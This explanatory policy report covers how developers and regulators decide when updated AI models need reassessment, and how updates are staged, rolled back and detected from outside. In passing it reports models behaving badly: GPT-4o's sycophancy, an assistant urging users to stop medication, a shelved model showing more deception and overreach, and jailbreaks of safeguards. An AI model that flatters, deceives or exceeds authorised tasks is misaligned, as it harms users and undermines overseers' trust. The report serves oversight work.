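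A developer could adopt such a plan voluntarily, but it would lack the legal force of a PCCP. Device makers follow their plans partly because the FDA authorised them and can act against a device that departs from its plan. A voluntary plan would still be useful if the developer published the criteria and results, because outsiders could then see when an update had failed or the developer had changed the criteria. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act similarly exempts changes to high-risk systems that the provider specified at the first assessment.

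In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risk, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October, US and UK regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to such products.

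A medical device can have a narrow purpose even when it is built on a general-purpose model. Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise hospital records for doctors. Doctors can count missing allergies and invented diagnoses, so the company could write a change control plan for improving its instructions or adding a new record format. But if it rents the model through an API, it doesn't control the weights or the serving software. It could test its product on a fixed version of the model, but the supplier will eventually retire that version. The replacement may be a different model altogether, which a plan for small improvements would not cover.

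## What makes developers and regulators reassess a frontier model

A device maker with an authorised change control plan knows which updates it can release and which need a new review. The developer of the friendlier assistant has no such agreement with a regulator, so it has to look for reassessment triggers in its own safety policy and in the laws that apply where it sells the assistant. These triggers are the stated conditions under which someone must evaluate a changed model again.

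Most of these triggers concern only very severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. An assistant that encouraged individual users to stop taking their medication would probably fall outside both policies. A developer could therefore follow its policy and still release an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

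### Triggers in the developers' policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or by automating research.

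The policy gives no measure of "significantly". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

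Anthropic compares a new model with models it has already analysed, which may be older than the latest version. This gives some protection against bio-creep. If the company released ten small updates without an analysis, it would have to compare the tenth with the last model it had analysed. But a system card can count as a public analysis, so the reference point may move with every card.

The rule for changes to safeguards is looser. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report, or to track noteworthy changes and generally report them in the next one. It could therefore change a classifier in the first month and disclose the change in the sixth, though it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Because classifiers account for most of the difference in cyber ability between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing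 a classifier could matter more than many changes to the weights.

A periodic report also relies partly on old evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. One limitation it lists is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, one of its two policies, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It says OpenAI will update a model's risk report if the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". This could happen through further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, or a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report unchanged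 if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed" or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but this wording doesn't oblige it to.

Under the framework, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons "may no longer hold". This record resembles a nuclear plant's licensing basis. An engineer could check a proposed update against it, much as a reactor operator checks a change against the safety report. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the conditions, so outsiders may be unable to make the same comparison.

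OpenAI's other policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), goes beyond the legal requirements. It calls for new tests when a significant change to a model's deployment, such as a major new feature, means that existing reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, though someone has to test an update to find such gains. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

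Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under version 3, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. Google's staff have to judge what is meaningful or material.

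In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower set of levels so that Google could notice less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls this an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### From fixed numbers to judgement

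The first versions of all three policies had numerical triggers based on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and also finds a method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests after every doubling, Anthropic's called for them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase.

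Anthropic's first policy also required tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods of drawing out what the model could do. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That revision kept the fourfold trigger, but the current policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, does not include it.

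Google's triggers became looser and then somewhat tighter. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with a plan to test Google DeepMind's most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". The later trigger, a "material increase in performance", is a lower bar.

Outsiders with the right records could check whether effective compute had quadrupled, but nobody can check whether a model is "significantly" more capable until someone defines the word. There are still good reasons to drop a compute trigger. It never covered the system prompt, tools or classifiers, and Betley's team made GPT-4o misaligned with only 6,000 examples, which would add very little computation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a policy institute, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't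 follow, and that the effect of the rewrite will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, combines fixed triggers with judgement. It schedules light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. Any material change then leads to a full assessment. METR doesn't claim that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and it leaves developers to justify their choice of triggers.

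### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of the results of its own tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

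These were faults in the model's behaviour, whereas many of the developers' triggers depend on increased capability. An update that left a public model equally capable but made it more deceptive might not meet Anthropic's trigger for an extra analysis or Google's for a new assessment. OpenAI found the faults by running alignment tests before the release, and it was willing to act on the results. In April 2025 it had released the GPT-4o update even though some testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

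A developer can also reassess a model after getting better evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that further tests had convinced the company that Astra did reach that level. A model at the Critical level can, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards.

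OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, argues for an earlier review. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule would be useful for models that are risky even inside the company, because a review just before public release comes too late for them.

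Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy already allowed it to pause even when no trigger required it to. Under the pause, the company still decides which updates to existing models count as new models.

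### Modified systems and models under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and for the general-purpose models on which companies build such systems.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The exemption for planned changes, including those a system makes by learning in use, resembles a PCCP, but the Act gives less detail than the FDA's guidance on how a provider should describe these changes.

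These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to a July article in the National Law Review. In general, the duties will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

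A business that turned the friendlier assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the legal duties of a provider, even if it had not changed the weights. Being able to discuss job applications does not by itself make the assistant a high-risk system.

Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, all development by the provider after the main training run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle", in a passage quoted by METR. If the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle. For example, a provider developing version 4.2 can't treat its assessment of version 4.1 as finished.

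A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know how much computation that training used and can't estimate it, it can set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk.

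Suppose the original model has a trillion parameters and its training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. A customer fine-tunes it on the 12,000 conversations in the friendly-chat dataset, each 500 tokens long, and makes two passes through them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 12,000 × 500 × 2 = 7.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

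This is about 1.4 million times below the threshold. The customer could have used 12,000 examples of insecure code with the same result. The threshold sensibly spares small companies the full duties of a model provider, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that it applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the rest of the deployed stack.

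### The Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, they must update a model's report when they have reason to think a material change has undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

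METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, requires a full assessment after material changes to a model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its circumstances, such as access to tools, allow it to do. The developer must also repeat the assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip this repeat assessment if capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer".

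OpenAI's version of the first exception mentions only capabilities. Suppose version 4.2 is no more capable than version 4.1 but flatters people more. That change in propensity would rule out the exception under METR's wording. Under OpenAI's, the developer could leave the report unchanged at the six-month check, unless it thought the flattery had undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

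Earlier drafts of the Code used the term "safely derived" for models made from an already assessed one, for example by training a smaller model to imitate it. The final Code instead uses "similarly safe or safer", which is judged against a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. There must also be no known differences between the two models, including in their tendencies and safeguards, that could foreseeably increase systemic risk.

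Version 4.2 might pass the benchmark condition, since its developer only wanted a change of tone. The code tool is a known difference, so the developer would have to explain why it couldn't increase systemic risk. Any harm done by the fine-tuning is harder to address, because a developer who hasn't looked for differences won't know of any and could argue that it has none to explain. NRC staff rejected a similar argument about changes to reactors.

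The developer first decides whether a change was material. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it can challenge a developer who decides that a change was not material.

### Substantially modified models in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

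The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report, but it does not define "substantially modified" itself. A developer can therefore choose a test that suits its models, and the public can hold the developer to it. But two companies could make the same update and disagree about whether it requires a new report, without either breaking the law.

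OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its framework under California's SB 53. Its main trigger for updating a report applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and it contains no separate test for a substantial modification. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI applies the same standard in California.

### The study of 143 changelogs

The number of updates such rules would cover depends on what developers change. The Future Society's study of 143 changelogs, the main attempt to count these changes, put the share of updates that could increase systemic risk at 61.1% and the share focused on safety and security at 4.8%.

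*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* sorts the updates into eight types and examines how each relates to the sources of systemic risk in the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Its examples include longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search for Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat. These belong to types that could increase risk, so the 61.1% is closer to the share of changes that a reactor operator would send for a full evaluation than to the share that would fail one.

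The total behind the percentages is also unclear. The article describes the 143 items as changelogs in one place and as model updates in another. Neither description fits the 61.1% figure, because 87 out of 143 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The figure must be a share of a different total, perhaps the number of individual changes within the changelogs.

Changelogs contain only what a developer chose to announce, so the study would have missed silent updates. It may also have undercounted safety work, since a developer might strengthen a filter without telling attackers about it. The findings support screening every announced update, but they don't show that three in five need a full assessment.

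The study's benchmark comparison is better evidence that the effects of updates accumulate. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. These gains may have been harmless, but a safety evaluation from the first release would have tested a noticeably less capable model.

The Future Society proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. It would allow a simpler assessment, or none, for minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools, and it recommends that regulators encourage safety improvements. A change to a model's personality is hard to place in these categories. The Future Society's article opens with GPT-4o's sycophancy, but a developer who thought it was only adjusting the model's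 tone could easily have classed that update as minor.

### Triggers for capability, drift and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the word "material" with triggers that depend on what changed, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies if an update moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how often the model refuses a fixed set of requests, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer would then have to fully re-evaluate the model. The refusal criterion extends the trigger to some behaviour, because a model can start refusing less without becoming more capable.

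A drift trigger applies if a model's answers to a large set of prompts change more than expected after an update. To measure this, a tester could convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compare the old version's full set of embeddings with the new version's. The threshold must allow for ordinary variation, so the tester would first compare two sets of answers from the old version. If the difference between the old and new versions exceeded the threshold, the developer would have to update the model's documentation but might not have to repeat its safety tests.

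A component trigger would require the developer to log and disclose, within a fixed time, any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). This trigger is the easiest to enforce because nobody has to measure the change's effect first. It would also produce the most disclosures, and a provider that edits its prompts every day might bury an important change among trivial ones.

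Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open how to calibrate them. On a test of 100 requests, an unchanged model could cross a two-point threshold for refusals by chance. A ten-point threshold would let the refusal rate fall from 98% to 89% without a full re-evaluation.

Developers might also train their models to do well on the reference tests while behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, but they don't expect this to remove the problem. Their scheme works best for models behind an API, since anyone can modify downloaded weights and the original developer would have no way to report those changes.

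### The friendlier assistant under each set of triggers

The table assumes that version 4.1 was the developer's most capable public model, that it had passed a full assessment, and that the EU and California rules cover it. The answers are judgements because most triggers depend on undefined terms.

| Triggers | Friendlier fine-tuning | New system prompt | Code-running tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably passes until the next Risk Report | Probably passes until the next Risk Report | Extra analysis only if it makes the model "significantly more capable" |
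| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably passes, perhaps after light tests | Probably passes | Reassessed if it materially increases risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Probably passes | Probably passes | Reassessed if it counts as a "meaningful" new capability |
| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Passes unless the assistant has a high-risk use, and in any case until December 2027 | The same | The same |
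| Commission's compute threshold | Passes, even if a customer does the training | Not covered | Not covered |
| METR's template, based on the Code of Practice | Light tests, then a full assessment if propensities change materially | Full assessment if the change is material | Light tests before release, and probably a full assessment |
| SB 53 | New report if the developer considers the model "substantially modified" | The same, though the law focuses on the model | The same |
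| The Future Society's proposal | Unclear | Unclear | Comprehensive assessment |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Re-evaluated if refusals change significantly; documented if answers drift | Disclosed, and re-evaluated if refusals change significantly | Disclosed, and re-evaluated if it adds a dangerous ability |

The code tool is the part most likely to lead to a reassessment, which is reasonable given what it lets the assistant do. The fine-tuning probably wouldn't trigger one under any of the three developers' policies, although it could unintentionally change the model's behaviour. A new tone would almost certainly shift the embeddings, so Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger would at least record the change.

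Several of these triggers are circular, because the developer must test for changes in capabilities or refusals only if it already knows they have changed. METR's template partly avoids this by tying light tests to events, such as the end of a training phase. The screening rule in 10 CFR 50.59 avoids it too, because doubt about an adverse effect is enough to require a full evaluation. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a dangerous-capability threshold when it could not rule that out. If the assistant's developer applied the same rule to updates, it would have to reassess version 4.2 before release.

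## Releasing, watching and reversing an update

The developer of the friendlier assistant may reassess version 4.2 and find nothing wrong, but its tests cover only the problems someone thought to look for. Releasing the update to a few users first limits the damage from any problem the tests missed, provided the developer notices it and can still restore the previous version.

### Staged release and stopping conditions

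The developer can run version 4.2 as a shadow before any user sees it. Version 4.1 answers each real request, while version 4.2 answers a copy of the request and only the developer sees its answer. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco does this with its detectors of attacks on language models. A retrained detector can unexpectedly block requests that the old one allowed, and a shadow test can show this before customers notice.

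Shadow testing is less informative for a chat assistant. The user's second message responds to version 4.1's answer, so the test can't show whether people would confide more in the friendlier version. The developer also has to isolate the code-running tool, or the shadow copy could change a user's files.

The next step is to give the update to a small random group of users and compare them with users who keep the old version over the same period. The table shows a possible plan, with invented figures.

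| Stage | Who gets version 4.2 | Example of a condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Nobody | It complies with more than 2 in 1,000 of the requests that version 4.1 refused |
| First release | 1% of users for three days | Reviewers confirm one dangerous medical answer |
| Wider release | 10% of users, then 50%, for a week each | Refusals of dangerous requests fall by more than one percentage point |
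| Full release | 99% of users | Complaints are clearly more common than among the 1% still on version 4.1 |

The developer should choose these conditions before the release, when nobody has a reason to defend the launch. User ratings alone would be a poor condition, since people in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

A small first release also gives little evidence about rare harms. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a day, so the first 1% of users have 10,000. If reviewers check all of these and find no dangerous dose, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 in 10,000. At full release, that rate would still mean 300 dangerous answers a day.

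Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the developer tests a harmless update for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches of data, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests correct for this. Swanda and colleagues note that collecting enough observations can take much longer than ordinary engineering schedules allow.

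### Why going back may not restore the old system

Rollback means returning users to the previous version. It is simplest when the provider keeps every version intact and can redirect traffic to any of them, as Cisco does with its detectors. A business that rents a model has less control, because the version it wants may no longer be available.

Facchini (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026) tested four models in September 2025 and tried to retest them a year later. By then, their makers had retired two, and a host had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests for it to version 3.8 eight weeks later, on 8 October. Facchini found that providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes, and that they had given less notice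 than they promised in the only two cases that could be checked.

After a rollback, stored memories can carry the effects of an update into the restored version. Suppose version 4.2 encourages a user to stop taking a medicine and saves a note that the user has made a confident decision and wants support. If the developer rolls back to version 4.1, it will read that note and may keep encouraging the user to stop. The developer could restore the memories from before the update, but users would lose everything else they had asked the assistant to remember since then. Recording which version wrote each note would at least let the developer find the suspect ones.

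Customers also adapt to a new version. A business that used to include a prompt instruction to be warm might delete it because version 4.2 is already warm, and add an instruction to keep answers short. If the developer then restores version 4.1, the business gets the old weights with a new prompt, a combination nobody has tested. The business may also have built a product on the code tool, which the rollback removes.

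A rollback can't undo what the assistant has already done, such as deleting a file. It also brings back any flaws that the update fixed, so if version 4.2 blocked a known jailbreak, returning to version 4.1 would let attackers use it again.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers and independent evaluators can't see a provider's release plan, so they have to infer changes from the model's answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023 and, according to Facchini, found large changes in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the versions were openly different and that the comparison took thousands of queries. The 2023 study is therefore better evidence that updates change behaviour than that providers update models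 secretly.

Later researchers looked for cheaper tests that could run on any API. One is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had models continue each of 25 short Wikipedia extracts about ten times. They counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If answers from one API match each other more often than they match answers from a second API, the two APIs are probably serving different models or using different settings.

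With a 5% false-alarm rate, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 of them. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by examining how it continued Wikipedia text, which is further evidence that fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's output on others. *You've Changed* (2025) applies two-sample tests to linguistic features of the answers instead.

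Token probabilities contain more information than the words alone, and some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. To check whether a model has changed, Chauvin's team sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records its log probabilities, which vary slightly even when the model stays the same. The team averages ten responses from before a possible change and ten from after it, and measures the gap between the averages. It then randomly splits the 20 responses into two groups many times. If almost none of the random splits produce such a large gap, the model or something around it has probably changed.

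The team compared detectors by the chance that each would give a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. On 290 altered copies of five small models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, Gao's method 0.670 and a set of algebra questions 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with Gao's method and $332 with the algebra questions. The main limitation of log-probability tracking is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

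Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do almost as well without the probabilities. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely, then repeat those prompts at temperature zero or as close to it as the API allows. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%, so a tester who used to see both tokens now sees only one. If one token had already been far ahead, the same update would have made no visible difference.

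*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a different problem, in which a reseller charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. The test repeatedly prompts a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. If the genuine model picks the number seven 40% of the time, it should usually do so between 13 and 27 times in 50 attempts, and a count well outside that range suggests a different model. The test combines the evidence from five such questions.

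| Method | Requests for each check | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, comparing whole answers | About 250 | Less than $1 per audit | Median of 77.4% for quantisation and watermarks |
| Log-probability tracking | 10, compared with 10 earlier ones | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Score of 0.915 on small changes |
| Nearly tied prompts | 15, from 5 prompts | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.90 on small changes |
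| Miao and colleagues, comparing choices | 250, from 5 prompts | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | More than 99.5% correct for complete swaps, for four models |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because swapping the whole model is much easier to detect than slight retraining. The method that uses nearly tied prompts scored 0.87 on its own test, even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

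These methods have also found changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints over more than four months, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models. Two hosts replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly. Tests with nearly tied prompts found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of these changes had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

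The researchers could not confirm most of the other changes. Frequent testing makes false alarms likely. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed, so Chauvin's team used much stricter rules on live services, such as counting a change only if it lasted at least four days.

An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. When Miao's team kept the same model but added a system prompt or altered its settings, the test often reported a difference. Such a result could lead a customer to accuse an honest reseller of fraud, but it is useful to an evaluator who wants to know about any change in the deployed stack. A provider could also recognise the test prompts, since a request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot, and send them to the old version.

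An evaluator can find out whether a change matters by repeating the original evaluation. Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered graduates of elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more than others. A year later, the same dated snapshot offered them 0.37 standard deviations more, and it no longer offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names.

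A joint test found that the overall pattern had changed, but none of the nine individual effects was significant under Facchini's stricter analysis. In Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and that change was significant under the stricter analysis. Since Facchini repeated each run only once, some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Each run took 5,400 requests, so a customer might make hourly checks with a detector that uses fewer requests and repeat the full evaluation only after an alarm.

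### The case for fast updates

A frozen model keeps its known flaws, and attackers have as long as they like to find new ones. In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. If a developer took two weeks to test and release each fix, anyone with such a jailbreak could use it for those two weeks.

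Swanda and colleagues argue that no known defence can stop every new attack on a language model, so defenders should concentrate on responding quickly. Cisco's analysts first write a rule that recognises the text pattern of a new attack. They check it against stored prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate requests, and can then release it without retraining a model. Cisco later releases a retrained detector, which takes longer to produce but recognises more variations. The problem is real, though Cisco has an interest in this argument because it sells such protection.

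The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows the danger of a fast release route that skips too many checks. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs in the core of its customers' operating systems. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but the company sent small files describing new attack patterns to everyone at once. On 19 July, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

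CrowdStrike's analysis found that the file relied on 21 input values, while the program supplied only 20. The automated checker was also designed for 21, so it approved the file. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they did not use the last value. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

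CrowdStrike had treated the file as content rather than software, so it released the file with fewer precautions than a software update, although either could crash the same computers. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a list of blocked phrases or a classifier threshold. Releasing the file to a few thousand computers first would have revealed the crashes within minutes, so CrowdStrike could have staged the release and still been fast. It later introduced staged releases for these files.

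A short trial would be less useful for some AI changes. Users will complain quickly if a new filter blocks every question about chemistry, but if it fails to block one kind of dangerous request, the people who benefit have no reason to report it.

### Urgent fixes in regulated industries

Regulated industries allow some urgent action before full approval. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the licensee of a US reactor may depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no action the licence permits would clearly protect them adequately. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. The licensee must tell the NRC as soon as practical, and always within an hour.

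The FAA can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which operators must follow, without first seeking public comment. It issued one on 7 November 2018, nine days after the first 737 MAX crash. The directive required operators to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it left MCAS unchanged. A second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then grounded the MAX and did not approve the revised software until November 2020. An urgent fix can be too weak as well as too hasty, so its issuer still has to check whether it solves the problem.

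For medical devices with premarket approval, the FDA lets makers introduce some safety improvements, such as a stronger warning on the label, before it approves them. Such a change is unlikely to make the device itself more dangerous. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant would be to switch off a tool or make a filter stricter. Retraining the model overnight to fix a jailbreak would be much harder to justify as an emergency measure, because the training could change other behaviour.

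### Who may change a model in use

Fast updates require someone with the power to change a model that other people depend on. In 2026 the Pentagon treated that power as a reason to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. The US military had used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

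Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the government's reasons from the appeals court's opinion. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and expressed doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

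Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic could not use technical means to enforce its usage policy or directly see how the military used the model. A monitoring safeguard recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't read them and the safeguard couldn't intervene.

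The government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage them, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

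On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product's operation for any reason. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions on how customers use its product.

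The two courts applied different legal definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the definition she used. Their accounts of updates are also compatible. Anthropic could not alter the copy the Pentagon was already running, but the Pentagon would eventually need a newer one, and Anthropic would decide how to train it. Any customer who buys a closed model is in the same position, so the majority's reasoning about updates would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

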